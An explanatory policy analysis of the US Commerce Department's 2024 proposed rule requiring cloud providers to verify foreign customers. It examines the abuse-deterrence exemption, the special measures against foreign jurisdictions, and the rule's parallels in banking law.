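# Abuse-deterrence exemptions and special measures in the proposed US customer-identification rule for cloud providers

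## The proposed rule and the identity checks it would have required

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal covered Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS), meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. Every US provider of IaaS would have had to keep a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a set of written procedures for collecting customers' details and verifying the identity of foreign ones. Banks run similar "know your customer" checks. Providers with an approved program for deterring abuse could have applied for an exemption, and Commerce could have barred or restricted accounts tied to particular foreign jurisdictions or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that also administers export controls,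 published the full text as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

### From the problem to the proposal

Foreign attackers use American cloud servers because they are cheap, quick to set up and easy to replace, and because they make traffic from abroad look domestic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes how attackers open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate. By the time law enforcement makes a legal demand for records, the attacker may have moved to another rented server and destroyed the evidence on the old one. Attackers are harder to trace when they rent through foreign resellers, which are foreign persons that hold accounts with US providers in order to resell the providers' IaaS products. These resellers might keep no record of who their customers are.

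President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021), on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. He gave Commerce 180 days to propose identity checks on foreign account holders, a procedure for exempting providers that follow good security practice, and "special measures" against accounts linked to particular jurisdictions or persons. He also listed the records that providers must keep, including the customer's national identification number. The order's main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President regulate transactions involving foreign interests during a declared emergency. The order relies on the emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

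Commerce missed the deadline. On 24 September 2021 it published only an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which listed questions for public comment by 25 October but included no draft rule. One of the questions, whether providers could check foreign customers without in practice checking everyone, has remained a problem for the scheme ever since. Commerce received twenty-one comments, and most of the commenters expected a burden on providers and wanted Commerce to weigh it against the gain to national security.

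On 29 January 2024 Commerce proposed a single rule to carry out two executive orders, and it took comments until 29 April. The CIP duty on US providers, the exemptions and the special measures rested on Order 13984, issued three years earlier. Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Trump revoked on returning to office, was the basis for two further duties. US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers verified customers too, and to report foreign persons who rented their machines to train certain large AI models.

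### What providers would have had to do

Commerce defined IaaS broadly, including free trials, virtual private servers and whole machines rented to a single customer. In its commentary, it said the definition also covered content delivery networks, proxy services and domain name resolution, but not domain name registration. American resellers counted as providers, though they could adopt the CIP of the company whose products they resold. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers were not counted as providers.

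Under a CIP, a provider would first have determined whether each customer was American or foreign. A foreign person is any individual or entity that is not a US person, and US persons include citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law and anyone located in the United States. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over it or who own or control at least 25 percent of it. A single foreign beneficial owner would have brought an American company's account within the rule.

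The proposed rule would have required providers to obtain from each foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner a name, an address, the place where the customer would use the product, the means and source of payment, an email address and a telephone number. Providers would also have had to record the IP addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the national identification number from Trump's list because it concluded from public comments that checking the number would unduly burden providers and that they could establish identity without it.

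The proposed rule allowed providers to verify customers' identities through documents, other sources or both, so long as their procedures fitted their risks and let them form a "reasonable belief" about who each customer was. The CIP had to set out what the provider would do when verification failed, including when it would refuse an account, how it would restrict an account while checks continued, and what redress it would offer legitimate customers who could not pass. Providers had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce thought this period was necessary to give law enforcement time to request them.

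The proposed rule would have required each provider to certify to Commerce every year that it had reviewed its CIP and updated it for new services and threats. The certification would also have covered the tools the provider used to detect malicious activity, its number of customers, a list of all its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign customers' accounts it had not yet verified. Commerce could demand a copy of any CIP within ten days and request an audit. The provider would also have had to ensure that each foreign reseller kept a compliant CIP, file the reseller's yearly certification, and end the relationship within 30 days of learning that the reseller had left a known failing uncorrected. Commerce expected to require compliance within a year of any final rule.

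Order 13984 contains no penalties, so Commerce used those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A wilful violation was a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Violations included failing to maintain a customer identification program (CIP), failing to file a certification, and continuing to deal with a foreign reseller that had no CIP.

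The proposed rule would also have created a separate duty to report some AI training. If a provider knew, or had reason to know, of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report the transaction. The report would have had to name the customer, estimate the amount of computation and describe how the customer protected the trained model from theft. Commerce planned to set the technical threshold for such models in later notices.

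### Commerce's estimates and the industry's reply

Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure is a core group of IaaS providers operating in the United States. The higher figure adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the Census Bureau's 2020 data. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that most of these resellers would probably be unaffected because they do not resell IaaS. Commerce put the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off expenses spread over ten years. It assumed that an employee would need an average of 20 minutes per customer to collect the details, verify them and make the record.

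The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group of cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and domain registrars, called these figures unrealistic. It calculated that Commerce had estimated $39 per check, and compared this with a 2022 survey of global banks by the firm Fenergo, in which one know-your-customer review took 31 to 210 days and cost $500 to $4,500.

The bank figures are a poor guide to checks on ordinary cloud accounts, though they may be relevant to large corporate customers with several layers of ownership. According to the Coalition's account of the survey, nearly all the banks had teams of 500 to 3,000 people on this work, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. That is at most eight reviews per employee per month, which suggests long investigations of complicated clients. Someone renting a small server is a different kind of customer, and the proposal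 required providers only to form a reasonable belief about a customer's identity, using methods they chose.

The Coalition's argument about volume is stronger. Commerce assumed that each firm would have between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year to check, and the Coalition could find no support for either number. At Commerce's price of $39 per check, its low estimate of $77,880 for running the programs would cover only about 2,000 checks a year across the whole country. That is hard to believe in a market that Commerce describes as dominated by four large providers. Checking a million new foreign accounts would cost $39 million at the same price, even without relying on the bank survey. The Coalition also pointed out that there are nearly 200 million live websites, and that providers would have to check many of their owners if the rule covered web hosting and content delivery.

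Commerce also left out the costs of rebuilding a sign-up process and storing identity records securely, which are certainly above zero. Its estimate covered the hours of operations managers and lawyers, including about two weeks of a manager's time to develop a CIP. One unnamed member of the Coalition thought that setting up a CIP would take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, though this estimate comes from an interested party and may be high.

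### Whether the checks would have worked

In December 2022, the White House asked the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a body of industry executives, to study how foreign attackers abuse American infrastructure. Four months before the rule was proposed, the committee concluded that attackers could probably evade identity checks. The fifth finding in its report, *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), is that verifying foreign customers by collecting national identification and other details, as Order 13984 envisaged, "would be unlikely to decrease" such abuse.

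NSTAC found no fast and accurate way to tell foreign customers from domestic ones in routine online business, so a rule aimed at foreigners gives attackers another reason to pose as Americans. The state-backed groups that worry investigators most are also the best at this. They can use American IP addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, or avoid signing up by taking over someone else's account. Experts who briefed the committee expected the trade in stolen identities to grow as a result. They also expected some attackers to move to uncooperative providers abroad, beyond the reach of American legal process, and feared that honest customers would leave too, which would benefit Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

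The finding deserves some weight, though less than the Internet Infrastructure Coalition put on it. It is a judgement drawn from briefings, and NSTAC acknowledged that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the trade-offs and that the scale of the abuse was poorly understood. The committee was also not disinterested, since its chair came from Microsoft and executives of Amazon and Broadcom led the study. Broadcom's Hock Tan put the point more mildly than the written finding does when he presented the report before the unanimous vote of 26 September 2023. According to the minutes, NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), he told members that identity checks "alone" were not likely to reduce abuse. Commerce's later text met two of the complaints. It dropped national identification numbers and extended the checks to foreign resellers, whom the briefers had thought the scheme did not clearly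 cover, though neither change helps against an attacker who passes for an American.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to prevent attacks, but the first purpose it gave for the rule was to have records ready when law enforcement asks for them. Even a check that stops nobody can leave payment records and connection logs that help investigators, including at resellers that would otherwise keep none. Some of the government officials who briefed NSTAC made a similar argument, saying that common data standards would help them monitor threats. At least one other official admitted having no data on whether the requirement would be useful, and industry briefers doubted that it would help even after an attack. Commerce said that it could not put a precise monetary value on the rule's benefits or calculate how many attacks there were.

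According to Commerce's summary, commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and many wanted record-keeping across a broad range of services. Some also hoped the rule would restore law enforcement's access to data held by domain name registries and registrars, which had become harder to get under European privacy law. They seem to have been at least as interested in the records as in deterrence.

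Checking all customers would also answer NSTAC's best objection, because posing as an American would no longer bring an exemption. But Trump's order covers only foreign persons, and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that IEEPA lets Commerce regulate dealings among Americans. The proposal tried a middle course, requiring providers to use "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a US person. Light checks would still let foreign customers pose as Americans, but the Coalition complained that strict ones would mean verifying everybody, so Americans would have to prove who they were to rent a server. Commerce had asked the public about this problem in 2021, and in 2024 it was still asking whether the data it proposed to collect would let providers tell US persons from foreign ones.

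NSTAC preferred to focus on what customers do once they have an account. Many providers already watch for unusual patterns of use, limit what new customers can rent and block sign-ups whose details do not match. The committee recommended that government and industry build these practices into a common framework, which Commerce could use as a basis for exempting providers from the identity checks.

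## The exemption for providers with an abuse-deterrence program

Section 7.306 of the proposed rule would have let providers replace identity checks with the kind of monitoring that NSTAC preferred. A provider could have set up an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP) to detect, prevent and mitigate malicious use of its accounts, and asked the Secretary of Commerce for an exemption from the CIP duties. An ADP covers both American and foreign accounts, so an attacker could not escape it by posing as an American.

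### What a program had to contain

The Bureau of Industry and Security organised the ADP around Red Flags, meaning patterns, practices or specific activities that indicate possible malicious cyber-enabled activity. A provider would first have identified the Red Flags relevant to its business, considering the accounts it offered, how customers opened and used them, how it monitored them and what attacks it had seen. Commerce suggested three categories of Red Flags: suspicious personal details or identity evidence, anomalous account activity, and warnings from customers, victims of identity theft, law enforcement or others. The provider would then have needed reasonable procedures to detect and respond to these flags, and to update the program as attackers' methods or its own business changed.

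The board of directors, a board committee or a designated senior manager would have had to approve the first written program and stay involved in running it. The provider would also have had to train staff as necessary and supervise how its resellers dealt with Red Flags. Commerce wanted the program to suit the provider's size, complexity and products, and did not prescribe particular software or response times.

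Suppose a company that rents out virtual servers receives a passport scan from a new customer, and the scan has the same photograph as one from an account the company closed last month. The company treats this as a Red Flag and monitors the new account. When the customer's server later starts trying passwords on thousands of machines elsewhere, the company suspends the account and contacts the customer. It gets no answer, so it closes the account and notifies the FBI. All of these steps are among the nine responses that Commerce listed. If the account had turned out to be hijacked, the company could instead have changed the passwords or reopened the account under a new number. The list also includes rejecting a new account, accepting only trusted methods of payment, and deciding that the flag needs no response or a different one.

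American lenders already run programs with this structure. The Red Flags Rule on identity theft, published in eCFR's *Identity Theft Rules* (2007), applies to financial institutions and creditors under the Federal Trade Commission's supervision. Its definition of a Red Flag matches Commerce's almost word for word, with identity theft in place of malicious cyber activity. As Commerce proposed for cloud providers, lenders must identify, detect and respond to Red Flags and update their programs, and their boards and staff have the same duties. The guidelines attached to the rule list nine responses in the same order as Commerce's. Only the seventh differs in substance, since a lender may stop collecting a debt, while a cloud provider could have limited the customer's methods of payment.

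The two schemes differ more in how they operate. A lender must have a program but does not have to apply for approval of it. A cloud provider could have chosen not to have an ADP, but would have needed the Secretary's approval to benefit from one. Lenders also have 26 examples of Red Flags to draw on, such as a home address that is really a prison or sudden activity on a long-dormant account, while Commerce gave only broad categories. The lenders' guidelines suggest verifying customers' identities as a way to detect Red Flags, and cite the customer identification rules for banks as a model. Commerce instead proposed to let providers look for Red Flags in place of verifying identities.

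### Applying for the exemption and keeping it

The company in the example would have applied by sending the Secretary a written description of its ADP. The Secretary could have asked for more information, and would have had to consult the heads of the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding.

The Bureau of Industry and Security listed five factors for the decision:

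- whether the size and complexity of the ADP suited the provider's products;
- whether the provider was good enough at deterring, detecting and responding to Red Flags;
- whether it supervised its resellers effectively;
- how far it cooperated with law enforcement by providing forensic information for investigations;
- whether it took part in a consortium for sharing and analysing data on abuse while protecting privacy.

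The company could cite the suspended account as evidence of detection and response, and its call to the FBI as initial evidence of cooperation. But Commerce did not assign weights to the factors, so if the company belonged to no consortium, it could not have known whether Commerce would reject its application for that reason.

An exempt provider would have had to keep its ADP up to date, notify Commerce of significant changes, and file a notice every year. It would also have had to require the same of any exempt foreign reseller. The proposed rule would have allowed Commerce to revoke the exemption "at any time", including to impose special measures against a foreign jurisdiction or person. Commerce proposed no criteria for revocation and no right of appeal.

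Commerce expected providers to comply within a year of a final rule, but it set no deadline for its own decisions on exemptions and did not suspend the CIP duty while it considered them. A provider without a CIP could therefore already have been in violation if Commerce refused its exemption in the thirteenth month. A sudden revocation would have put it in the same position.

### Which duties the exemption would have lifted

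The paragraphs of § 7.306 are inconsistent about which sections an exempt provider would not have had to follow. Paragraph (b) lists § 7.302, which requires a CIP, and § 7.304, which covers reporting to Commerce about it. Paragraph (e) adds § 7.305, on inspections and compliance assessments. Paragraph (e) is more sensible because § 7.305 also requires all providers to maintain a written CIP, so under paragraph (b) alone an exempt provider would still have had to keep one.

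Paragraph (a) is much broader, allowing exemptions from everything in this part of the rule except § 7.308, on AI training reports, and § 7.309. Taken literally, it would have let Commerce exempt a provider from the special measures in § 7.307 too. Commerce probably did not intend this, because Order 13984 permits exemptions from the identity rules, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's commentary described the exemption as covering §§ 7.302 through 7.305.

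All the versions keep the AI training reports, so even a provider with an excellent ADP would have had to file them.

An exempt provider would still have had to ensure that each foreign reseller kept a CIP, unless Commerce had also approved that reseller's ADP. Resellers would have found this approval hard to obtain on their own. Kelly and Saade (2025), in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, point out that resellers typically know who their customers are but cannot see what those customers do. A reseller would presumably have had to rely on the provider for monitoring. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted Commerce to extend a provider's exemption to all its resellers automatically, and to confirm that an ADP need only cover a company's IaaS products.

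The exemption would also have made investigations harder. Because the record-keeping duty is part of § 7.302, exempt providers would not have had to collect or keep identity details for law enforcement. Voluntary cooperation counted in an application for the exemption, but a provider can hand over only the records it has kept. Kelly and Saade accept this drawback because they consider keeping attackers off American servers more important than having records of them. Their view is reasonable if monitoring does keep attackers out, but investigators would be worse off after a successful attack.

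### Whether the exemption should have been the main route

Some commenters in 2021 urged Commerce not to allow any exemptions, believing that exemptions would defeat the purpose of Order 13984. Many others hoped Commerce would publish best practices that providers could adopt to avoid the cost of the new rules. In 2024 several trade groups went further and asked Commerce to put the ADP first. CCIA, whose members include major cloud providers, called in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* for the ADP to become the "primary method" of dealing with abuse. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, supported ADPs and wanted Commerce to drop or sharply narrow the CIP requirement. In an April 2024 letter that Kelly and Saade reprint, the Institute for Security and Technology also recommended reversing the presumption in favour of CIPs.

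This would have required a standard for judging ADPs, which Commerce did not have. In 2024 it was still asking whether there were best practices it could base exemptions on, and its only example was better management of event logs. BSA (2024), a software trade group, proposed a "self-serve" exemption, with no application, for any provider that met named standards such as ISO cybersecurity certifications. Commerce could then have checked compliance when it chose. Voci suggested drawing on the security technologies that federal agencies must use, including zero trust architecture, which treats no user or device as safe by default.

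Both suggestions would have made decisions more predictable, but they rely heavily on standards for protecting an organisation's own systems. A company can keep intruders out of its network and still rent servers to them. The list of best practices in Kelly and Saade deals more directly with abuse by customers. Several providers drafted the list before the study began, and Kelly and Saade adopted it with changes. Under it, providers would score new accounts for fraud risk, examine the riskier ones before giving them computing resources, act promptly on outside reports of abuse, and hold resellers accountable when a pattern of abuse appears among their customers. They would also set measures for reducing abuse and track their results, so Commerce could have examined those results as well as written procedures.

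The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that the exemption would free providers from collecting identity data. One of Commerce's categories of Red Flag was suspicious identity evidence, which a provider can detect only if it collects such evidence. The objection is only partly right, because Commerce offered the categories as examples and a provider could have relied on other signs. Providers do, however, use identity data to detect abuse. According to Kelly and Saade, they typically compare a new customer's IP address, location, email domain, company information and payment details. If these are inconsistent, some providers ask the customer to show government identification to a camera, and in rare cases they pay an outside firm for a full identity check. An ADP would have let a provider limit such checks to risky accounts, whereas a CIP would have required it to verify every foreign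 customer.

The Coalition also thought that an ADP would probably be more burdensome than a CIP. Commerce's figures don't show whether this is true, because the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed in its cost analysis that every company would develop, implement and update a CIP, and did not estimate the cost of the exemption. The burden probably depends on the provider. A large company that already has a fraud team would mainly have had to document its work, obtain senior approval and file the annual notices. Voci notes that smaller companies often lack the money for tools to prevent fraud and account takeovers or to analyse logs. The Coalition could well be right about these companies, even though Commerce would have accepted a simpler program from a smaller provider.

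### The proposed consortium

Commerce hoped a consortium would help with this problem. The consortium would have given smaller providers tools and expertise for analysing shared data, and advice on improving their abuse-deterrence programs. Providers could first have tried the technology in a test environment run by industry or the federal government.

Kelly and Saade spent a year working out how such a consortium might operate. Their working group consisted mainly of cloud providers but included an expert on customer checks in finance. It met government officials once to discuss attackers' methods. Microsoft paid for part of the project. The study is therefore a good guide to what providers would accept, but it did not test whether a consortium would reduce abuse.

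The main argument for a consortium is that attackers spread their work across several companies. One member of the working group described small workloads that are hard to detect. Some were on competitors' platforms, where the member's company could see part of the activity but could do nothing about it. A tip from one provider could help another find the rest of the operation.

The study recommends starting with American providers of all sizes, then admitting reputable foreign providers and later prominent cybersecurity firms. Government agencies would exchange tips and briefings with the consortium but would not be standing members. If they were, the public might see the consortium as a surveillance program, and providers might legally become agents of the government, which would raise constitutional questions about searches of customers' data. The study favors an existing non-profit trade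 association as host, because a new organization would take longer to start.

The work would proceed in three stages. Providers would begin by exchanging advice and warning signs informally. They would then choose a host, agree on common data formats and test software. In the last stage they would connect their detection systems through federated learning, a way of training a shared AI model without pooling the underlying data. It works as follows:

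1. The consortium sends every member the same starting model.
2. Each member trains its copy on its own records of normal and abusive accounts.
3. Members send back the changes in the model's numerical settings, called weights, and keep the customer records to themselves.
4. The consortium combines the changes into a new model, perhaps giving more influence to larger or more reliable datasets, and sends it out for another round.

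Weights can still reveal something about the data used to train them. Members could add random noise to hide individual contributions, though too much noise makes the model less accurate. They could also encrypt the weights so that the consortium can combine them without reading them.

There is little evidence for this last stage. Kelly and Saade cite an experiment on malicious web addresses in which participants improved their detection by an average of eight to 15 percent, but most of their working examples come from medical imaging. Cloud providers record account activity in different formats, so they would have to agree on common ones before training could begin. An attacker who got into the consortium might also feed the model false data and train it to miss certain behaviour. Kelly and Saade raise this danger but don't settle how to prevent it. Exchanging tips is more likely to work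 because it needs little new technology, and it could start much earlier.

### Time limits, refusals and revocation

Commerce's one-year deadline for CIPs left little time to build a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore asked Commerce to suspend the deadline for providers making a good-faith effort to establish an ADP. If the effort failed, they would then have a year to build a CIP. The Institute also wanted Commerce to specify the minimum elements of an ADP and to give providers a reasonable chance to fix a deficient one before losing the exemption. Kelly and Saade, like CCIA, predicted that without such assurances providers would choose a CIP because it carried the least legal risk, even if they thought an ADP would be more useful.

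The other trade groups asked for similar protections. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a timetable for decisions, more detailed standards, and a way to appeal revocations. Without these, it considered the exemption's benefits "more illusory than real." If Commerce rejected the self-serve exemption, BSA wanted a timeline, a temporary exemption while an application was pending, documented reasons for any refusal or revocation, and a chance to appeal or correct the problem.

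Voci asked for the longest delay. A provider would not have needed a CIP while Commerce considered its application or during an appeal against a refusal, and would then have had at least two years to build one. This would have encouraged providers to file weak applications just to postpone the identity checks. The Institute's proposal is better because it limits the pause to good-faith efforts and keeps the period for building a CIP at one year.

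Voci wanted Commerce to give a full, evidence-based written explanation when revoking an exemption, and to let the provider fix its ADP before having to build a CIP. The request is fair, since a provider that has relied on an exemption needs time to build a CIP. Commerce might have needed to act immediately if attackers were using an exempt provider's servers, but it could have limited immediate revocation to emergencies and given notice in all other cases.

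## Special measures against foreign jurisdictions and persons

Section 7.307 would have let the Secretary of Commerce issue orders, called special measures, deciding for the whole American industry which customers to turn away. A CIP or an ADP would have left that decision to each provider. An order could have covered the accounts of foreign persons located in a named jurisdiction, or those of named foreign persons wherever they were. Either kind could have banned the accounts or set conditions on them, and both would have extended to accounts held by resellers.

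### The tests and the decision

To act against a jurisdiction, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to conclude that it has "any significant number" of foreign persons who sell US IaaS products that attackers use, or who obtain such products directly for malicious cyber activity. To act against a person, the Secretary would have needed reasonable grounds to conclude that the person has an established "pattern of conduct" of doing either. Trump's *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* defines "jurisdiction" to include territories and regions within countries, and Commerce adopted that definition.

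The Bureau of Industry and Security listed three factors for judging a jurisdiction:

- whether attackers have obtained US IaaS products from sellers there, including foreign resellers;
- how far the jurisdiction is a source of malicious cyber activity;
- whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how well American officials have fared in getting information about activity there.

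A jurisdiction could therefore have qualified because its resellers were careless, even if the attackers lived elsewhere.

The Secretary would have considered four factors for a foreign person, namely how much that person uses US IaaS products for attacks, how much others use the products that person sells for attacks, how much legitimate business depends on those products, and whether milder action would be enough. The list for jurisdictions does not include the last two factors. Commerce would have considered a jurisdiction's legitimate business only later, when choosing a measure.

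At that step the Secretary would have had to consider whether a measure would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage, and how badly it would affect legitimate business involving the target. Trump's order also required the Secretary to consider national security, law enforcement investigations and foreign policy. Commerce added US supply chains and public health or safety. Commerce did not weight these factors, so the Secretary could have imposed a measure even if it seriously harmed American providers.

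The Secretary could have opened an investigation on their own initiative or on a referral from another agency or a US provider. The Secretary would have had to consult the heads of the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would then have issued an unclassified written determination summarising the evaluation, and notified one committee in each house of Congress within 10 days.

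### How long a measure would have lasted

Suppose a foreign company rents servers from an American provider and resells them to several thousand small businesses. Ransomware gangs are among its customers, and it ignores repeated complaints about them. The provider refers the company to the Commerce Department, which investigates. On 1 January the Secretary issues a determination that bars every US provider from maintaining an account for the company.

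If the Secretary issues a determination on 1 January that bars providers from serving a reseller, Commerce has until 11 January to notify Congress. Under § 7.307, the measure is imposed immediately, but providers need not act on it for 180 days, so they could serve the reseller until 30 June. The determination lapses after 365 days, on the following 1 January, unless Commerce has by then published a notice finding that the measure is still necessary. Without an extension, the ban would bind providers for at most 185 days. Extensions could make it last much longer, because the section limits neither their length nor their number.

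Commerce's commentary gives a different timetable, in which a determination takes effect 30 days after publication in the Federal Register. If Commerce published the determination on 1 January, the ban would start on 31 January and run for 335 days.

The 180-day delay probably comes from a misreading of Order 13984. The order counts its 180 days from the final identity-check regulations, which would have given the industry one period to prepare, after which Commerce could have acted quickly. Section 7.307 instead gives providers a new 180-day delay with every determination. This would have given both the reseller's honest customers and the gangs time to move their data.

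The provider in the example might have had to act much sooner under the separate 30-day duty to drop a failing foreign reseller. That duty applies to the provider that has the evidence, but a special measure would also have stopped the reseller from opening an account with another American provider.

### Where the wording is loose

Commerce didn't say how many abusers would be a "significant number" or whether it would consider the total or the rate. A large country with millions of cloud customers could easily have more abusers than a small country where abuse is far more common. Commerce also didn't define "pattern of conduct." The test doesn't require a reseller to know what its customers are doing, so a large reseller with decent controls might meet the test because some attackers get through. The factors on legitimate business and milder action would have helped such a company only if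 the Secretary gave them enough weight.

The description of the first measure has two further problems, both of which Commerce copied from Trump's order. First, it covers accounts opened by foreign persons in the listed jurisdiction, "or by any U.S. IaaS provider" for a foreign person, without limiting the second group to that jurisdiction. Read literally, this wording would let Commerce restrict the accounts of foreigners everywhere after a finding about one country. That can hardly be the intention, since the heading refers to accounts "within certain foreign jurisdictions", but a final rule should have stated the limit. Second, the description includes only jurisdictions where many people *offer* products that attackers use. The measure would therefore not clearly apply to a jurisdiction that met the test because many of its residents themselves rent servers for attacks.

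Trump's order limits the second measure to accounts opened or maintained "in the United States". In its 2021 advance notice, Commerce asked whether that phrase referred to the customer's location or the server's. Commerce's proposed § 7.307 widens the measure by leaving the phrase out, although the phrase still appears in the accompanying commentary.

The most serious omission is a procedure for the people affected. Section 7.307 gives the target no hearing before a determination, no appeal afterwards and no way to ask for removal. A reseller could at least read the Secretary's reasons and try to change its conduct before Commerce considered an extension, but an innocent customer in a listed jurisdiction would have no misconduct to correct.

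If Commerce banned accounts from a particular country, a small software company there that keeps its clients' records on an American server would lose the server because of what other people in the country had done. It could not apply for an exception by showing that its own record was clean. An American citizen living next door could keep an account, since the measure covers only foreign persons. The company might try to sue under some other law, but Order 13984 states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

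Commerce could have reduced this harm by imposing conditions, such as a stricter identity check, instead of a ban. In 2021 it asked whether restrictions should cover everyone in a jurisdiction or only specific persons or accounts there. The 2024 text leaves that choice to the Secretary. Commerce had also asked how providers could determine a customer's location, which attackers can fake. The software company would lose its account if it gave its real address, while a nearby attacker could avoid the ban by claiming to be in another country.

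### The model in banking law

The design closely follows Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which lets the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with foreign jurisdictions, banks, transactions or accounts "of primary money laundering concern". Commerce named the Section 311 rules as a similar framework in its 2021 notice. One heading in § 7.307 refers to targets of "primary malicious cyber-enabled activity concern", a term that does not appear again in the section.

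Section 311, as codified, and Commerce's proposed rule both require reasonable grounds, consideration of legal assistance treaties, competitive harm and legitimate business, and a 10-day notice to Congress. Section 311 is more specific about what makes a jurisdiction suspicious. For example, the Treasury must consider how the volume of financial transactions in a jurisdiction compares with the size of its economy. A similar comparison between abusive and legitimate accounts would have made Commerce's "significant number" standard easier to apply.

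Section 311 also has a wider range of measures. The Treasury can require banks to keep records of transactions, identify the beneficial owners of accounts, or identify the customers who use two kinds of account that foreign banks hold in the United States. The Treasury can impose the fifth and harshest measure, a prohibition or conditions on those accounts, only by regulation. It can impose the other four by order, but it must propose a rule at the same time, and the order lapses after 120 days if the rule is not final. Commerce could have banned cloud accounts by issuing a determination, without first proposing the ban for public comment.

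Congress has since let the Treasury act by order, without issuing a rule, in some cases. A 2021 addition to the U.S. Code allows this for money laundering concerns connected with Russian illicit finance, and the U.S. Code's *Designation of transactions of sanctioned persons as of primary money laundering concern* allows it for those connected with opioid trafficking. Commerce's proposed measures resemble these newer powers but would have covered malicious cyber activity from anywhere.

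Section 7.307 gives its targets more protection than Section 311 in two respects. It requires an unclassified explanation, whereas Section 311 does not and allows the Treasury to show classified evidence to a judge without the other side present. Measures under Section 7.307 also have an expiry date. *USA Patriot Act* (2008), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the lack of deadlines under Section 311 caused problems. According to the Hawaii Reporter's summary, three proposed measures had stayed open for three to five years, and the Treasury withdrew two of them only after GAO raised the cases.

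Foreign officials told GAO that the Treasury sometimes gave them too little information to act themselves. Justice Department officials warned that countries might cooperate less on other cases if they thought a Section 311 action was unsubstantiated. The Treasury acknowledged these concerns but still considered the tool effective. The Justice Department's warning applies even more to Commerce's scheme, which counts poor cooperation as a reason to list a jurisdiction, because listing could make that cooperation worse.

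A proposed measure can do great damage before it becomes law. On 13 February 2018 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) announced a plan to bar American banks from holding accounts for ABLV, Latvia's third-largest lender. The ECB (2018) reported that depositors rushed to withdraw their money and the bank lost access to dollar funding. The ECB had the Latvian regulator freeze payments, and on 23 February it determined that the bank was failing or likely to fail. Latvia's guarantee fund protected eligible deposits only up to €100,000. FinCEN eventually withdrew the proposed rule because ABLV had lost its licence and was in liquidation.

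Latvian authorities later brought criminal charges against ABLV's owners and senior managers, but the non-binding proposal against the bank also harmed its ordinary depositors. Banks often close accounts as soon as FinCEN announces a finding, according to *FinCEN Names Latvian Bank Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2018).

A cloud reseller can't suffer a bank run, and its customers can copy their data to another company if they have time, which they might not. Section 7.307 gives providers 180 days before they must act, but they don't have to keep serving anyone until then. A provider facing IEEPA penalties and bad publicity could well close the accounts on the first day. Commerce could have prevented this by requiring providers to give customers notice and a chance to retrieve their data.

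### Objections and existing powers

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, some commenters in 2021 wanted Commerce to rely on powers the government already had, such as the Treasury's sanctions procedures and Commerce's authority to prohibit certain transactions in information and communications technology and services (ICTS). Others predicted that the mere threat of special measures would send foreign customers to foreign cloud providers, or doubted that the measures would work.

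Commerce replied that it had drawn on the Treasury's sanctions procedures, among other sources, and had tried to minimise costs to American business. It also planned to use information from its ICTS reviews when deciding on special measures. This doesn't explain why the existing powers were insufficient. Commerce also didn't adopt the right to petition for removal from the list, the part of the sanctions procedures that targets would have wanted most.

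The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued that special measures were "likely unnecessary" because Commerce could already use export controls to restrict exports of cloud services to certain countries or companies (ITIF, 2021). These controls include the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties subject to special licensing requirements.

The argument is convincing for named persons, though sanctions support it better than export controls do. The 2015 emergency order that Order 13984 relies on already lets the Treasury block the property of people engaged in significant malicious cyber activity. Americans generally may not provide services, including server rentals, to someone whose property is blocked. A special measure would mainly have added a milder option, such as allowing an account with conditions.

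Existing powers are a poorer substitute for the measure against jurisdictions than for the one against persons. Sanctions on a whole country usually reach far beyond its cloud accounts. The ICTS authority mainly covers foreign technology entering American supply chains, not foreigners renting American servers. Export controls were written for goods, software and technology sent abroad, and in 2021 it was doubtful whether they covered access to a server that stayed in the United States. The jurisdiction measure would therefore have given Commerce a new power, but it is also the measure most likely to hurt innocent customers.

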